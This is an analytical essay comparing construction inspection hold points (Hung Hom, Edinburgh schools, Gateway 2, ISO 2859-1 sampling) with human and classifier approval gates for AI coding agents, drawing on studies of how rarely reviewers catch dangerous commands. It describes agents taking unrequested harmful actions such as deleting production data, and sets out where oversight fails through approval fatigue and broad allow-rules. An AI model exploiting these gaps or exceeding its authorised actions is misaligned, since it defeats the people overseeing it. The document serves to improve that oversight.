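MTR's engineers were similarly strict about some steel bars that crews had drilled into existing concrete in the southern tunnels. They found no records of pull-out tests on these bars, so they counted the bars as having no strength. They made a smaller deduction for the 7 percent of the project's steel, around 4,000 tonnes, that had not gone through an approved laboratory, even though every sample the laboratory tested had passed.

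In the formula for when a stop is worthwhile, these costs belong in L, the loss when an error is found late. They also show that L can be large even when there is no error, because the client may pay to fix good work if nobody can prove it is good.

### What Hong Kong decided to change

The South China Morning Post reported that Hong Kong's transport secretary and MTR's chief executive apologised when the inquiry published its final report, and that the government promised a new department to oversee railways. MTR was already moving its RISC forms to a digital system called iSuper. This should remove the photocopier as an excuse and make late forms easier to spot, but it won't by itself ensure that engineers inspect the couplers.

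Several of the recommendations by Hartmann and Hansford deal with that second problem, or with the reasons that the first one lasted so long:

- MTR should clarify whether RISC forms are formal certificates. Under its rules it had to keep inspection certificates for 12 years but could destroy the forms as soon as the project ended.
- It should report bad work and bad processes separately. A missing form could then count as a non-conformance even when the steel was fine.
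- The government should consider having its monitoring consultant check the quality system as well as cost, programme and public safety.
- The coupler's manufacturer should find a more foolproof way to show that a bar is fully connected, so that an inspector does not depend on counting the threads left outside.

The last of these is easy to overlook because it changes the product, not the inspection procedure. A coupler that visibly shows a bad connection would help every inspector, including a tired one with a poor torch. A deletion tool that always displays its record count would similarly help an agent's reviewer.

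Hartmann and Hansford also wanted someone independent of the government to audit progress after 12 months. They had recommended something similar in their interim report of February 2019, and a year later they knew of no action on it.

### School walls in Edinburgh

On January 29, 2016, a storm brought down part of an outer wall at Oxgangs Primary School in Edinburgh. About nine tonnes of masonry fell before any children had arrived. The city later closed 17 schools built under the same public-private partnership while engineers examined them. The architect John Cole led an independent inquiry for the council and reported in February 2017.

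Metal ties were supposed to hold the wall's inner and outer layers together across the gap between them. Cole found that the bricklayers had set too few of the ties deep enough in the mortar. The contractor's supervisors missed this, and neither the partnership nor the council had arranged adequate independent inspection of the walls as they went up. The council had relied on a contract that made the partnership responsible for quality.

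A bricklayer covers the wall ties row by row, so a single hold point at the finished wall would come too late. Someone has to inspect the ties as the wall goes up, or work has to stop for an inspection after the first few rows. The contract made clear who was liable for a bad wall, but making someone liable did not ensure that an independent inspector saw the ties before the bricks covered them.

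### Test results for Washington's Silver Line

Universal Concrete Products, a Pennsylvania company, made precast concrete panels for stations on the second phase of the Silver Line, a rail extension in the Washington area. Precast panels arrive on site already hard, so whoever accepts them depends heavily on the factory's test records. One important test measures the air in the fresh concrete, because tiny bubbles help the panel survive freezing and thawing.

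The company's staff falsified quality records for the panels. A former employee exposed the practice in a whistle-blower lawsuit. The US Department of Justice prosecuted the company's quality control manager, who pleaded guilty in 2018 to conspiracy to commit wire fraud.

The forms at Hung Hom were incomplete, which gave people a reason to ask questions. The panel records looked complete, so a reviewer who checked only that each panel had a passing result would have found nothing wrong. A hold point that depends on documents is only as reliable as their source, so the releasing authority needs to repeat some of the measurements itself.

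### Waiting for approval in England

Since October 2023, developers in England have needed the Building Safety Regulator's approval before they start building a high-rise residential block, generally one of at least seven storeys or 18 metres. This hold point, called Gateway 2, covers the entire building and is the second of three checkpoints that the government introduced after the Grenfell Tower fire killed 72 people in 2017. If the regulator misses its deadline, the developer can't treat the silence as approval.

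The regulator was supposed to decide on new buildings within 12 weeks, but in 2025 decisions typically took more than six months. Developers blamed a slow and understaffed process, while the regulator said that many applications lacked the information needed to show that the building would be safe. The queue also delayed work on existing towers, including the replacement of dangerous cladding, so residents lived with the hazard for longer.

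Both explanations can be true, because incomplete applications use up the reviewers' time. In a simple model with one reviewer, randomly timed requests and reviews of varying length, the average wait before a review begins is

**ρ / (1 − ρ) × the average length of a review**

where ρ is the share of time that the reviewer is busy. At 50 percent, a request waits for the length of one review. Suppose that 40 percent of requests then start to fail and come back, and fail again at the same rate. Each request now needs about 1.7 reviews, the reviewer is busy 83 percent of the time, and each wait is five times as long as before. At 95 percent it would be 19 times as long. A modest rise in bad applications can therefore produce a very long queue, even if the reviewers work as fast as ever.

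The regulator kept work stopped at Gateway 2 while the queue grew, whereas MTR's inspectors let work continue and neglected the forms. An operator who adds hold points to an agent's tasks without adding reviewers is likely to have one of these problems. Gateway 2 shows that a mandatory stop needs enough reviewing capacity from the day it starts, including time for resubmitted requests.

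## How often human reviewers catch a dangerous step

More reviewers would shorten a queue like the one at Gateway 2, but a reviewer with plenty of time can still approve something dangerous. The formula for when a stop is worthwhile includes d, the chance that the check finds an error. Most of the deletion examples set d at 70 percent, and Zhang and colleagues assumed in their simulation that human approval removes 96 percent of failures. In an experiment with 1,053 people, reviewers caught 13.6 percent of dangerous commands.

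### One dangerous prompt per session

Anthropic reported the experiment in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default in Claude Code. It paid the testers, hired through a research vendor, to take part in a coding study. They worked in a test environment rather than in their own code, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

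The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Anthropic also counted the cases where the two disagreed, and the rest of the table follows from those counts:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Person blocked** | 137 | 6 |
| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 |

Adding human review to the classifier would have helped very little. People blocked only six of the 116 dangerous commands it allowed, so requiring approval from both would have caught 943 commands instead of 937. If people's misses had been unrelated to the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. The commands the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too.

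Testers also did worse as a session went on, blocking about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early on but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This looks like approval fatigue, the decline in attention when people have to approve many mostly harmless actions. A developer could reach 50 prompts quickly, since a single request to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens, according to Wang and colleagues.

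The classifier's block rate stayed flat, so the later commands probably weren't harder. But the testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest, for instance by clicking through quickly from the start. Unless the vendor placed the dangerous prompt at random, some of the drop may come from that difference rather than from fatigue.

With this many testers, the sampling error on the 13.6 percent is only about two percentage points either way. How well the result applies to ordinary work is much less certain. A tester in somebody else's test environment has little to lose from a bad command, while a developer connected to a real database might read more carefully. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, and the commands were clearly dangerous, both of which should have made the task easier.

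Anthropic also ran the comparison on its own product. A reviewer who refused every prompt would have scored 100 percent, and Anthropic published no false-alarm rate from the experiment for either side.

### Prompts, plans and flagged sessions

In normal use, people approve 97 percent of Claude Code's permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many of them click without reading. But the approval rate is almost no help in estimating d, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything was safe. If one prompt in 1,000 were dangerous, someone who refused only the dangerous prompts would approve 99.9 percent. Actual users refuse about 30 in 1,000, and in that case at most one of those refusals could be about a real danger. Estimating d therefore required the planted command.

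Users reject 39 percent of the plans that Claude Code presents, so they evidently read plans closely enough to disagree with them, but the disagreement may have little to do with danger. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports the reasons 203 developers gave for interrupting coding agents. The most common were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65 percent), chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54 percent) or changed more than they had asked for (51 percent). Only 34 percent mentioned a risky or destructive command.

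People probably reject plans for a similar mix of reasons. A user might reject a plan because they want the agent to use a different library, without having noticed any danger. Researchers could test detection directly by hiding a dangerous step in a plan and counting how many people notice it, but nobody appears to have published such a test.

Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't seem to be more careful with its approval prompts. Of the developers in the survey who said they carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the others it was 67 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent said they often approved actions this way, compared with 43 percent of those who didn't. The gap remained after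 Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much people used agents. These self-reports don't measure how many dangerous actions anyone let through.

Anthropic's other production figures come from sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, in accounts whose owners had agreed to share data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. In 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode, it found harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database.

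Both percentages are shares of flagged sessions only, and Anthropic didn't publish how often the safety system flagged sessions in each mode. If it flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual approval sessions, the overall rate of serious harm would be the same in both modes. Users may also have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Many had created rules that let whole families of commands run without a prompt, so a person didn't see every command even under manual approval. The comparison shows that serious unrequested harm occurs under manual approval in real work, but it can't show how much of the difference the classifier caused.

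### Tests by other researchers

No independent group appears to have repeated Anthropic's experiment, but others have tested classifiers and people separately. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic permission checkers in three widely used coding agents and found that they wrongly approved 54 to 93 percent of actions that went beyond the user's request. An action can exceed a request without looking dangerous, so this result doesn't contradict the 89 percent figure. But an operator shouldn't expect a classifier to catch nine out of ten unauthorised actions of every kind.

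People did much better in a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*. Yan had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise an assistant through a simulated day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. Participants who decided on every action blocked about 60 percent of those seven.

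A second group saw only the ten actions that a model referred to them. The model referred all seven unrequested actions, but the participants still approved 46 percent of those seven.

A third group wrote standing rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They could set each rule to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. This group blocked only about 40 percent of the unrequested actions. Most of the rest got through because a participant approved them when asked, not because a rule allowed them. Yan recruited some of this group later without random assignment, which weakens the comparison with the other two.

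Several things could explain why Yan's participants did so much better than Anthropic's testers. Unrequested actions were common, and there were at most 18 decisions. Each prompt also described the action in plain language, so participants could judge whether the day's tasks called for it without understanding a shell command. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, since a person who approves $12 of travel insurance may want it. In the group that decided on every action, 88 percent approved an unrequested call to the airport, but only 21 percent approved a public post saying that the user was travelling.

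### Cracks in steel bridges

Bridge inspectors also miss a great deal. Moore, Phares and colleagues (2001) ran a study for the US Federal Highway Administration in which working inspectors examined bridges whose condition the researchers had already recorded. UTRC, a university transportation research centre, reports that 49 inspectors from 25 states took part. The results below are for two close-up inspections of steelwork described in the study's report, *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges*.

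| Defect | Inspectors who reported it |
|---|---|
| Failed paint, first inspection | 42 of 42 |
| Failed paint, second inspection | 29 of 44 |
| Three bolt defects, second inspection | About 25% on average |
| Crack planted in a weld, first inspection | 3 of 42 |
| Missing rivet head, also planted | 2 of 42 |
| Seven apparent weld cracks, second inspection | 3.9% on average |

An inspector could describe peeling paint accurately and still miss a weld crack. The inspectors who found weld cracks worked more slowly, got closer to the welds and looked at them from several angles. Finding a crack also slows an inspector down, which could partly explain why they took longer. They also tended to inspect fewer bridges per year than average. Moore and colleagues concluded that only some inspectors were looking for that type of defect.

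Campbell, Snyder and colleagues (2019), in *Probability of Detection Study for Visual Inspection of Steel Bridges*, later gave inspectors a clearer task. They built a test frame at Purdue University with cracks in known places, and told the inspectors that any piece could have one. Thirty inspectors examined the painted steel from a lift, taking just over four hours on average. On average, they found 65 percent of the 70 cracks. The best inspector found 60 and the worst 22. A crack an inch long had only a 50 percent chance of being found.

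The inspectors also reported an average of 90 cracks that weren't there, about twice the number of real ones they found. Each false report would have required another look or a further test. When 11 of them first inspected the structure from the ground, they found only 4 percent of the cracks, partly because the steel hid some from view.

Telling inspectors what to look for plausibly explains some of the rise from 3.9 to 65 percent, but the two studies also used different cracks and structures, so the rise doesn't measure that effect alone. Both studies tested inspections of old bridges, while an inspector at a hold point checks new work against a drawing and a list. That is closer to the Purdue test, where inspectors were told what to look for, especially if the list names items like the couplers that nobody at Hung Hom thought they had to inspect.

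### Rare targets

People often miss things that rarely appear, even when they know what they are looking for. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues had volunteers search for tools in cluttered images that resembled baggage X-rays. The volunteers missed about 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, and about 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

Mitroff and Biggs later found the same effect outside the laboratory. In *The ultra-rare-item effect*, they analysed millions of searches from a game in which players screen luggage for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players found 92 percent of items that appeared more than 1 percent of the time, but only 27 percent of those that appeared less than 0.15 percent of the time.

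Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes an experiment by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe. Specialists missed 30 percent of the cancers when the images were mixed into normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12 percent of the same cancers when the images were in a set where cancer was common. The researchers chose the cases for the study, so 30 percent isn't the hospital's overall miss rate. In Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, they suggest that rarity may account for roughly half the cancers that screening misses, and that people have little voluntary control over the effect.

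*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007) offers a partly different explanation. When targets are rare, people get used to answering "no" quickly, and sometimes they press the "no" button even though they have seen the target by then. Volunteers who could correct their last answer caught many of these mistakes. An agent's harness could wait a few seconds after an approval before it acts, and provide a cancel button. The delay would help someone who clicked too fast, but not someone who didn't understand the command.

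Anthropic's testers missed 86 percent of dangerous steps, a far higher share than Wolfe's volunteers missed when only 1 percent of searches contained a tool, so rarity is probably not the whole explanation. The volunteers had been told to search for tools, while the testers were trying to finish a coding task and nobody had told them to search for anything.

A classifier that blocks suspicious calls can raise the share of dangerous ones among those a person reviews. Suppose again that one call in 1,000 is dangerous, and take the rates from Anthropic's earlier tests, in which auto mode blocked 0.4 percent of harmless calls and 83 percent of overeager ones. For every 1,000 calls, it would block about four harmless ones and 0.83 dangerous ones, so about one in six blocked calls would be dangerous. The mammography result suggests that a person who reviewed only the blocked calls would be more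 alert than one who saw all 1,000. But they might still approve many dangerous calls. In Yan's second group, seven of the ten prompts were unrequested actions, and people approved nearly half of them.

### Checks at the edges of a run

The evidence from OpenClaw users is about how much different checks bother people. In *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use*, Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a language model to sort 73,093 Reddit posts by people who had used the agent. They then closely read a sample of 240 excerpts, 40 of them about whether users could see, approve and answer for what the agent did. In those excerpts, users were content with controls they set before a run and records they read after it, but complained when the agent stopped partway and needed an answer.

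One user of an AI agent had a single rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human", and personally decided only whether to send them. Another complained that the agent kept asking for permission to do things they had already told it to do. A third ran the agent on a computer without a screen, where the approval windows never appeared, and had to keep a browser open to approve each step by hand.

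Ma and colleagues separate three controls that people often group together as human oversight. A gate is a limit that the user sets once, a record is something to check afterwards, and a request needs an answer while the agent is running. The rule about sending shows that a gate can still pause a task partway through. That pause bothered the user less because they had chosen where it would happen and it protected one obviously important step.

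None of this measures how many dangerous actions the users caught. They may simply find a check before or after a run more pleasant. The posts also come from early adopters, and one person may have written many of them. By contrast, *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 48 participants preferred confirmations during a task to a single one at the end. That preference also doesn't show how often people catch a dangerous action.

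Some direct evidence suggests that people often miss faults when they check an agent's work at the end. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people each did six short programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code passed the automatic checks but broke a less obvious requirement. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. They fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 cases, or 39 percent. In 79 percent of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

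Participants spent almost twice as long on the tasks where they resolved the fault as on the others (10.8 minutes against 5.8). Their success rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second, after they had seen how their first solutions did, though practice may explain part of the improvement. People readily noticed that something was wrong when the automatic checks failed visibly, so it helps to turn as many requirements as possible into tests.

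Ma and colleagues suggest that an approval should last for the scope the user granted, so that the agent doesn't ask again about a settled step. This would remove many of the prompts that users complain about. But Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115, warn that someone who repeatedly approves the same thing may be doing so out of fatigue rather than preference. An approval should therefore last only if the user deliberately chose its scope, not because they have approved the same step many times.

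### How many stops, how large, and what to show

The case for fewer stops is fairly strong, but fewer stops won't be enough. Suppose a session has 100 prompts, one of them dangerous, and the reviewer catches 17 percent of dangers in the first half and 5 percent in the second. The average chance of catching the danger is 11 percent. Cutting the session to ten prompts, with the dangerous one still among them, raises that chance to only 17 percent if nothing else changes. Turan goes further, claiming that a gate that refers 500 actions a day to a person can be less safe than one that refers five. Anthropic's figures support the idea that fewer referrals can be safer, but they can't establish how many are best.

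If d is 13.6 percent instead of 70, the stop in the earlier example of a deletion with a day-old backup would no longer be worthwhile, because it would save about $8 and cost $20. With no backup, the stop would still save about $136 before its own $20 cost, lowering the expected total cost from $1,000 to about $884. A tested restore would lower it to $10 plus maintenance. Low detection rates therefore strengthen the case for spending money first on ways to undo steps, and reserving human stops for steps that nobody can reverse.

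The evidence on how large each stop should be is weaker, because no experiment has compared how well people catch dangers at stops of different sizes. A single command is often too small, because the reviewer can't see what it is for. A whole finished change can be too large, and 55 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey said that large or multi-file changes were difficult to review. The most promising size is one complete decision, such as deleting 412 named customer accounts, whether that takes one command or twenty. A plan can identify those decisions in advance, which gives users another reason to read it besides the 39 percent rejection rate.

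What the reviewer sees probably matters at least as much. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected code changes were less likely to approve four risky types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings, without close review. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) proposes running each shell command in a sandbox first, so the approver can judge its observed effects. Someone approving the deletion would then see which 412 accounts it had removed. The prompt should also name the fault to look for, such as an account with a recent order, because the bridge inspectors who found cracks were those who had looked for them.

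An operator can measure d in its own work by copying Anthropic's method. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends planting known errors to check whether reviewers still catch them, rotating people between tasks, and keeping the review away from anyone who benefits from an approval. The planted prompts must be harmless if someone approves them. A precise estimate takes many prompts. If reviewers catch seven out of 50, the true rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 26 percent. An operator who had assumed 70 percent would still learn from that result that the plan needed to change.

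## Removing stops as a record builds, and restoring them

A contractor whose concrete has passed every test for months can reasonably ask to test it less often. Clause 6.6 of PC-QA1B, the quality specification from South Australia's Department for Infrastructure and Transport, lets a contractor that can show consistent results propose cutting the frequency of an inspection or test by up to half, or by more if the contract allows it. The proposal is a hold point, so the contractor must keep testing at the full rate until the client releases it. If a non-conformance then turns up in the material, process or activity concerned, the reduction lapses and the contract's minimum frequency applies again.

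Clause 6.6 doesn't specify how many good results are enough, or how long a contractor must wait before proposing another reduction. It also allows fewer tests but not fewer hold points. A contractor granted a reduction may take half as many concrete samples, but the client's engineer must still release every reinforcement cage before the pour. The clause is therefore no precedent for removing an agent's approval gate because the agent has done well. An operator can still copy the procedure, in which one party argues for fewer checks, another decides, and a single fault restores them.

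### Switching rules for batches

Manufacturers have numerical rules for the same decision. Under ISO 2859-1, the international standard for pass-or-fail sampling, an inspector checks a random sample from each lot, or batch, and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of faulty items. Inspection starts at a normal level and is tightened or reduced depending on the results. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026), the current edition, makes tightening automatic, which protects the buyer. Reduction is an incentive for the producer, and whoever is responsible for the inspection decides whether to allow it.

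The rules also apply outside factories. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2025), the final draft of the current edition, lists data, records and administrative procedures among the things they cover. Vandenbemden (2026), in *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1*, adds that they apply to suppliers inside a company, so a firm could use them for work its own agent hands to another department.

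SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* and Instron's *Acceptance Sampling* give the thresholds:

| From | To | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Reduced | A switching score of at least 30, steady production, and approval |
| Reduced | Normal | One lot not accepted, irregular production, or another reason for doubt |
| Normal | Tightened | Two lots not accepted out of five or fewer in a row |
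| Tightened | Normal | Five lots in a row accepted |
| Tightened | No more sampling | Five lots not accepted during tightened inspection |

In the simplest sampling plans, each accepted lot adds 2 to the switching score and a failed lot resets it to zero, so a producer needs 15 accepted lots in a row to qualify for reduced inspection. ISO lists no change to these numbers among the main changes in the 2026 edition, so they probably still apply.

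Suppose an agent codes a company's invoices, and each day's invoices form one lot:

| Lots | Result | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 1–15 | All accepted | Score reaches 30; the finance director approves reduced inspection |
| 16–24 | All accepted | Reduced inspection continues |
| 25 | Not accepted | Back to normal |
| 26–30 | All accepted | Score reaches 10 |
| 31–33 | Two of the three not accepted | Tightened inspection |
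| 34–38 | All accepted | Back to normal |
| 39–53 | All accepted | Score reaches 30; the director can approve reduced inspection again |

The agent lost its reduction after one bad day and needed 28 more days to earn it back. Even without the failures on days 31 and 33, it would have needed 15 days.

The 2026 edition also adds skip-lot inspection to the switching rules. According to ISO's final draft, when the results for ten lots in a row meet the criteria and the producer has a satisfactory quality system, inspectors check only two lots in five and accept the rest without inspection. Inspectors choose the lots at random, so the producer can't take special care with the ones they will check. Random selection would be just as useful for an agent's work, because a busy reviewer who can choose will tend to pick short, easy runs.

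### Dodge's plan for a continuous stream

Agents often produce a stream of single actions rather than daily batches. In 1943 the statistician Harold Dodge published a plan for this kind of production, which *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) describes:

1. Check every item until i in a row have passed.
2. Then check only a fraction f of the items, chosen at random.
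3. When a check finds a fault, go back to checking every item.

For example, suppose a reviewer checks an agent's updates to customers' addresses, with i at 50 and f at one in ten. The first 30 updates pass, but update 31 has the wrong postcode, so the count starts again. Updates 32 to 81 all pass, and the reviewer begins to check one in ten. At update 240 the reviewer finds another fault and returns to checking everything. Updates 241 to 290 pass, and sampling resumes. By then the reviewer has checked about 147 of the 290 updates.

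Factories often use longer runs and smaller samples. In an example log on eMilSpec, a site that reproduces US military standards, an inspector finds a fault at unit 16,290, checks the next 228 units without finding another, and then samples one unit in 96. Inspectors can apply the same plan to whole batches, as SQC Online's *Switching Between Screening and Sampling According to CSP-1* explains.

If each item has the same chance p of being faulty, the long-run share that the reviewer checks is

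**f / (f + (1 − f) × (1 − p)^i)**

For the address updates, this gives:

| True fault rate | Share checked | Faults left after the reviewer corrects those found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 16% | 0.84% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.4% |

A worse agent automatically gets more checking, so the share of faults left over never averages more than about 2.2 percent. An operator can therefore start the plan without knowing how good the agent is.

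That guarantee depends on reviewers finding every error in the updates they check. Suppose the agent gets 4 percent of updates wrong and the reviewer catches 13.6 percent of the errors, the rate at which Anthropic's paid testers caught dangerous commands. The reviewer would then see long runs of apparently clean work and check about 13 percent of the updates. Of all updates, 3.9 percent would still be wrong, almost as many as with no review.

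Factories can detect this with a "checking inspection", which ASTM (2011), a standards organisation, defines as sampling items that inspectors have already passed to see how well they are inspecting. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Single- and Multi-Level Continuous Sampling* also covers what to do when this check finds a defect. Planting errors in an agent's approval requests would likewise show how well reviewers are checking them.

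### What a clean record proves

If an agent fails in a share p of its runs, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent. It is roughly

**3 / n**

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. After 100 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent. It takes 1,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to 0.3 percent, and 3,000 to bring it down to 0.1 percent.

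Whether 3 percent is acceptable depends on what a failure costs. By the earlier cost formula, a stop is worthwhile when p × d × (L − r) is greater than c. Here p × d is the share of reviews that find an error. If reviewers have found none in n reviews, that share is probably below 3/n, so the record justifies removing the stop only when

**n > 3 × (L − r) / c**

With the illustrative costs from the earlier examples:

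| Step | L | r | c | Clean reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes data, tested restore | 500 | 50 | 20 | About 70 |
| Same, with only a day-old backup | 3,000 | 50 | 20 | About 440 |
| Same, with no backup | 50,000 | 50 | 20 | About 7,500 |
| Reinforcement before a pour | 400,000 | 5,000 | 2,000 | About 590 |

Rare steps where a mistake does serious harm keep their stops longest, because they need more clean reviews and accumulate them slowly. An agent that makes ten deletions a day without a backup would need 750 days to accumulate enough. It would take 590 clean inspections to justify pouring a footing without one, and a bridge has far fewer footings than that, so the record from one project could never be long enough.

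The 3/n figure is an upper bound, so the true failure rate may be much lower. An operator who uses it to decide when to remove a stop will sometimes keep one that a good agent no longer needs. When a failure would be serious, that is usually better than removing a stop too early.

The formula for n doesn't contain d, because a record of reviews counts only the errors that reviewers find. A clean record can therefore show that a stop is useless without showing that the agent is safe. If reviewers catch 13.6 percent of errors, 100 clean reviews are compatible with an agent error rate of up to 22 percent. The operator should then improve the check or make the step easier to undo, rather than conclude that the record justifies giving the agent more freedom.

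The runs also have to be independent. When one misunderstanding can spoil all 200 batches of a job, 200 clean batches are closer to one success than to 200. Counting jobs instead of batches is safer, as is counting each kind of step separately, because 3,000 faultless searches don't show that an agent handles deletions correctly.

One failure damages a long record less than a reader of clause 6.6 might expect. In 3,000 runs, a single failure raises the upper bound on the failure rate only from 0.10 to 0.16 percent. But this calculation assumes a constant failure rate. A failure may be the first sign that something has changed, in which case the earlier runs are no longer evidence of the current rate. Checking every run for a while is a way to find out whether it has.

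### When a change voids the record

PC-QA1B requires each work lot to be a continuous portion of uniform or representative work, produced under essentially consistent conditions. The contractor must treat any part that looks different as a separate lot. ISO likewise applies its sampling rules separately to each producer and each production process.

Under the US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, a producer may switch from inspecting every unit to sampling only if all units have the same configuration and come from stable conditions. The producer must return to inspecting every unit if either condition ceases to hold, if production stops for more than three operating days, or if a sampled unit has a fault. A design change therefore brings back full inspection even if no unit has had a fault.

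An agent's configuration includes its model, instructions and tools, and the data it works on is one of its conditions. A strict translation might be:

| Change | What happens to the record |
|---|---|
| New model | Starts again for every kind of step |
| New instructions | Starts again for the steps they affect, or for all steps if nobody can tell |
| New tool or wider access | Starts from zero for steps that use it; the rest stands |
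| New customer, database or body of code | Starts separately for that work |
| Long break | Stands if someone confirms that the data and connected systems are unchanged |

Instructions are the hardest case. Correcting a spelling mistake in them probably changes nothing, while adding "avoid unnecessary questions" could affect every step where the agent used to ask.

Developers often replace a model within months, so under the rule for new models, an agent that needed 750 days to earn its record would probably never finish. A newer model may well make fewer mistakes overall, but it can still fail at a step the old one handled reliably, so the old record can't simply pass to it.

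An operator can put off a new period of full review by staying on a fixed model version for as long as the provider offers it. When the version has to change, the operator can test the new model on copies of past tasks in a sandbox, where it might repeat 440 old deletions overnight without risk. These runs are still a different work lot from live ones, because nobody else is changing the data and the agent gets no new requests. They can reasonably shorten the period of full review but shouldn't replace it.

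A team can remove or restore stops based on an agent's record only if the log includes the model version, instructions and tools for each run. Without these details, nobody can tell which runs to count together.

### How agents gain autonomy now

Clause 6.6 settles who decides on a reduction, on what evidence, and what reverses it. Agent systems settle these things much more loosely:

| Change | Who decides | Evidence | What reverses it |
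|---|---|---|---|
| Less testing under clause 6.6 | The client | Consistent results | One non-conformance, automatically |
| Full auto-approval | The user | The user's own experience | The user |
| A broad allow-rule | The user | None required | The user; auto mode suspends it |
| No more prompts for actions the user always approves | The harness | Past approvals | Depends on the design |
| Auto mode by default | Anthropic | Tests and data from many users | The user or an administrator; repeated blocks |

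Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval about 20 percent of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40 percent. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops), compared with 5 percent among people with around ten sessions.

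Anthropic infers that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent and intervene when necessary. This is plausible, but the figures don't show that these users catch dangerous actions. Someone who has turned off approval prompts can't use them to refuse a bad step, so some interruptions will replace refusals. Claude sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32 percent) or because the agent was slow or doing too much (17 percent). None of the five common causes Anthropic lists is a dangerous action. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more comfortable with autonomy from the start.

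Users don't seem to rebuild trust from scratch when the model changes. From late September 2025 to early January 2026, the length of Claude Code's longest turns, the top one in a thousand, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. The rise was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed, along with better models. If users had treated each new model as a new work lot, these turns should have become shorter after each release while users checked it. But the longest turns come from unusually ambitious sessions, so most users may have behaved differently.

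By June 2026 many users had removed prompts more permanently. Anthropic reported that 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule letting some shell commands run without a prompt, and that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Five percent allowed any shell command. Another 43 percent allowed any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive because a Python program can also delete files. A quarter of interactive sessions started in bypass mode, which skips all permission prompts.

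These rules fall far short of the construction standard. Clause 6.6 limits a reduction to the material or activity with the good record. A user who has approved twenty harmless test runs in Python has evidence only about test runs, but the rule also allows a script that empties a database. A fault doesn't cancel the rule either, so if a script deletes the wrong folder, the agent can still run another the next day. Auto mode suspends the broadest rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it.

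A harness could also stop asking about any kind of action that a user has always approved. This at least relies on a record, but of the user's approvals rather than the results. If an action were dangerous every time and the user had a 13.6 percent chance of refusing it at each prompt, the user would still approve it ten times in a row about 23 percent of the time. At the 5 percent detection rate of testers late in a session, the figure is 60 percent. The harness should count only actions that someone later confirmed were correct.

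When Anthropic made auto mode the default, its tests and session data were much better evidence than one user's impression. But they cover typical users and commands, so they can't show how the agent will perform on a particular company's database. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

Auto mode also has a rule for restoring stops. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to manual approval. With a false-alarm rate of 0.4 percent, the chance of three unrelated false alarms in a row is about one in 16 million. Three blocks in a row therefore suggest that the agent keeps attempting something dangerous or that the classifier keeps blocking the same harmless step, and a person should look in either case.

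The threshold is looser than the single non-conformance in clause 6.6. There is some reason for this, since a blocked action hasn't done any harm yet and some blocks are false alarms. At the payroll company Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions had at least one block, so a one-block rule would have sent those sessions back to manual approval.

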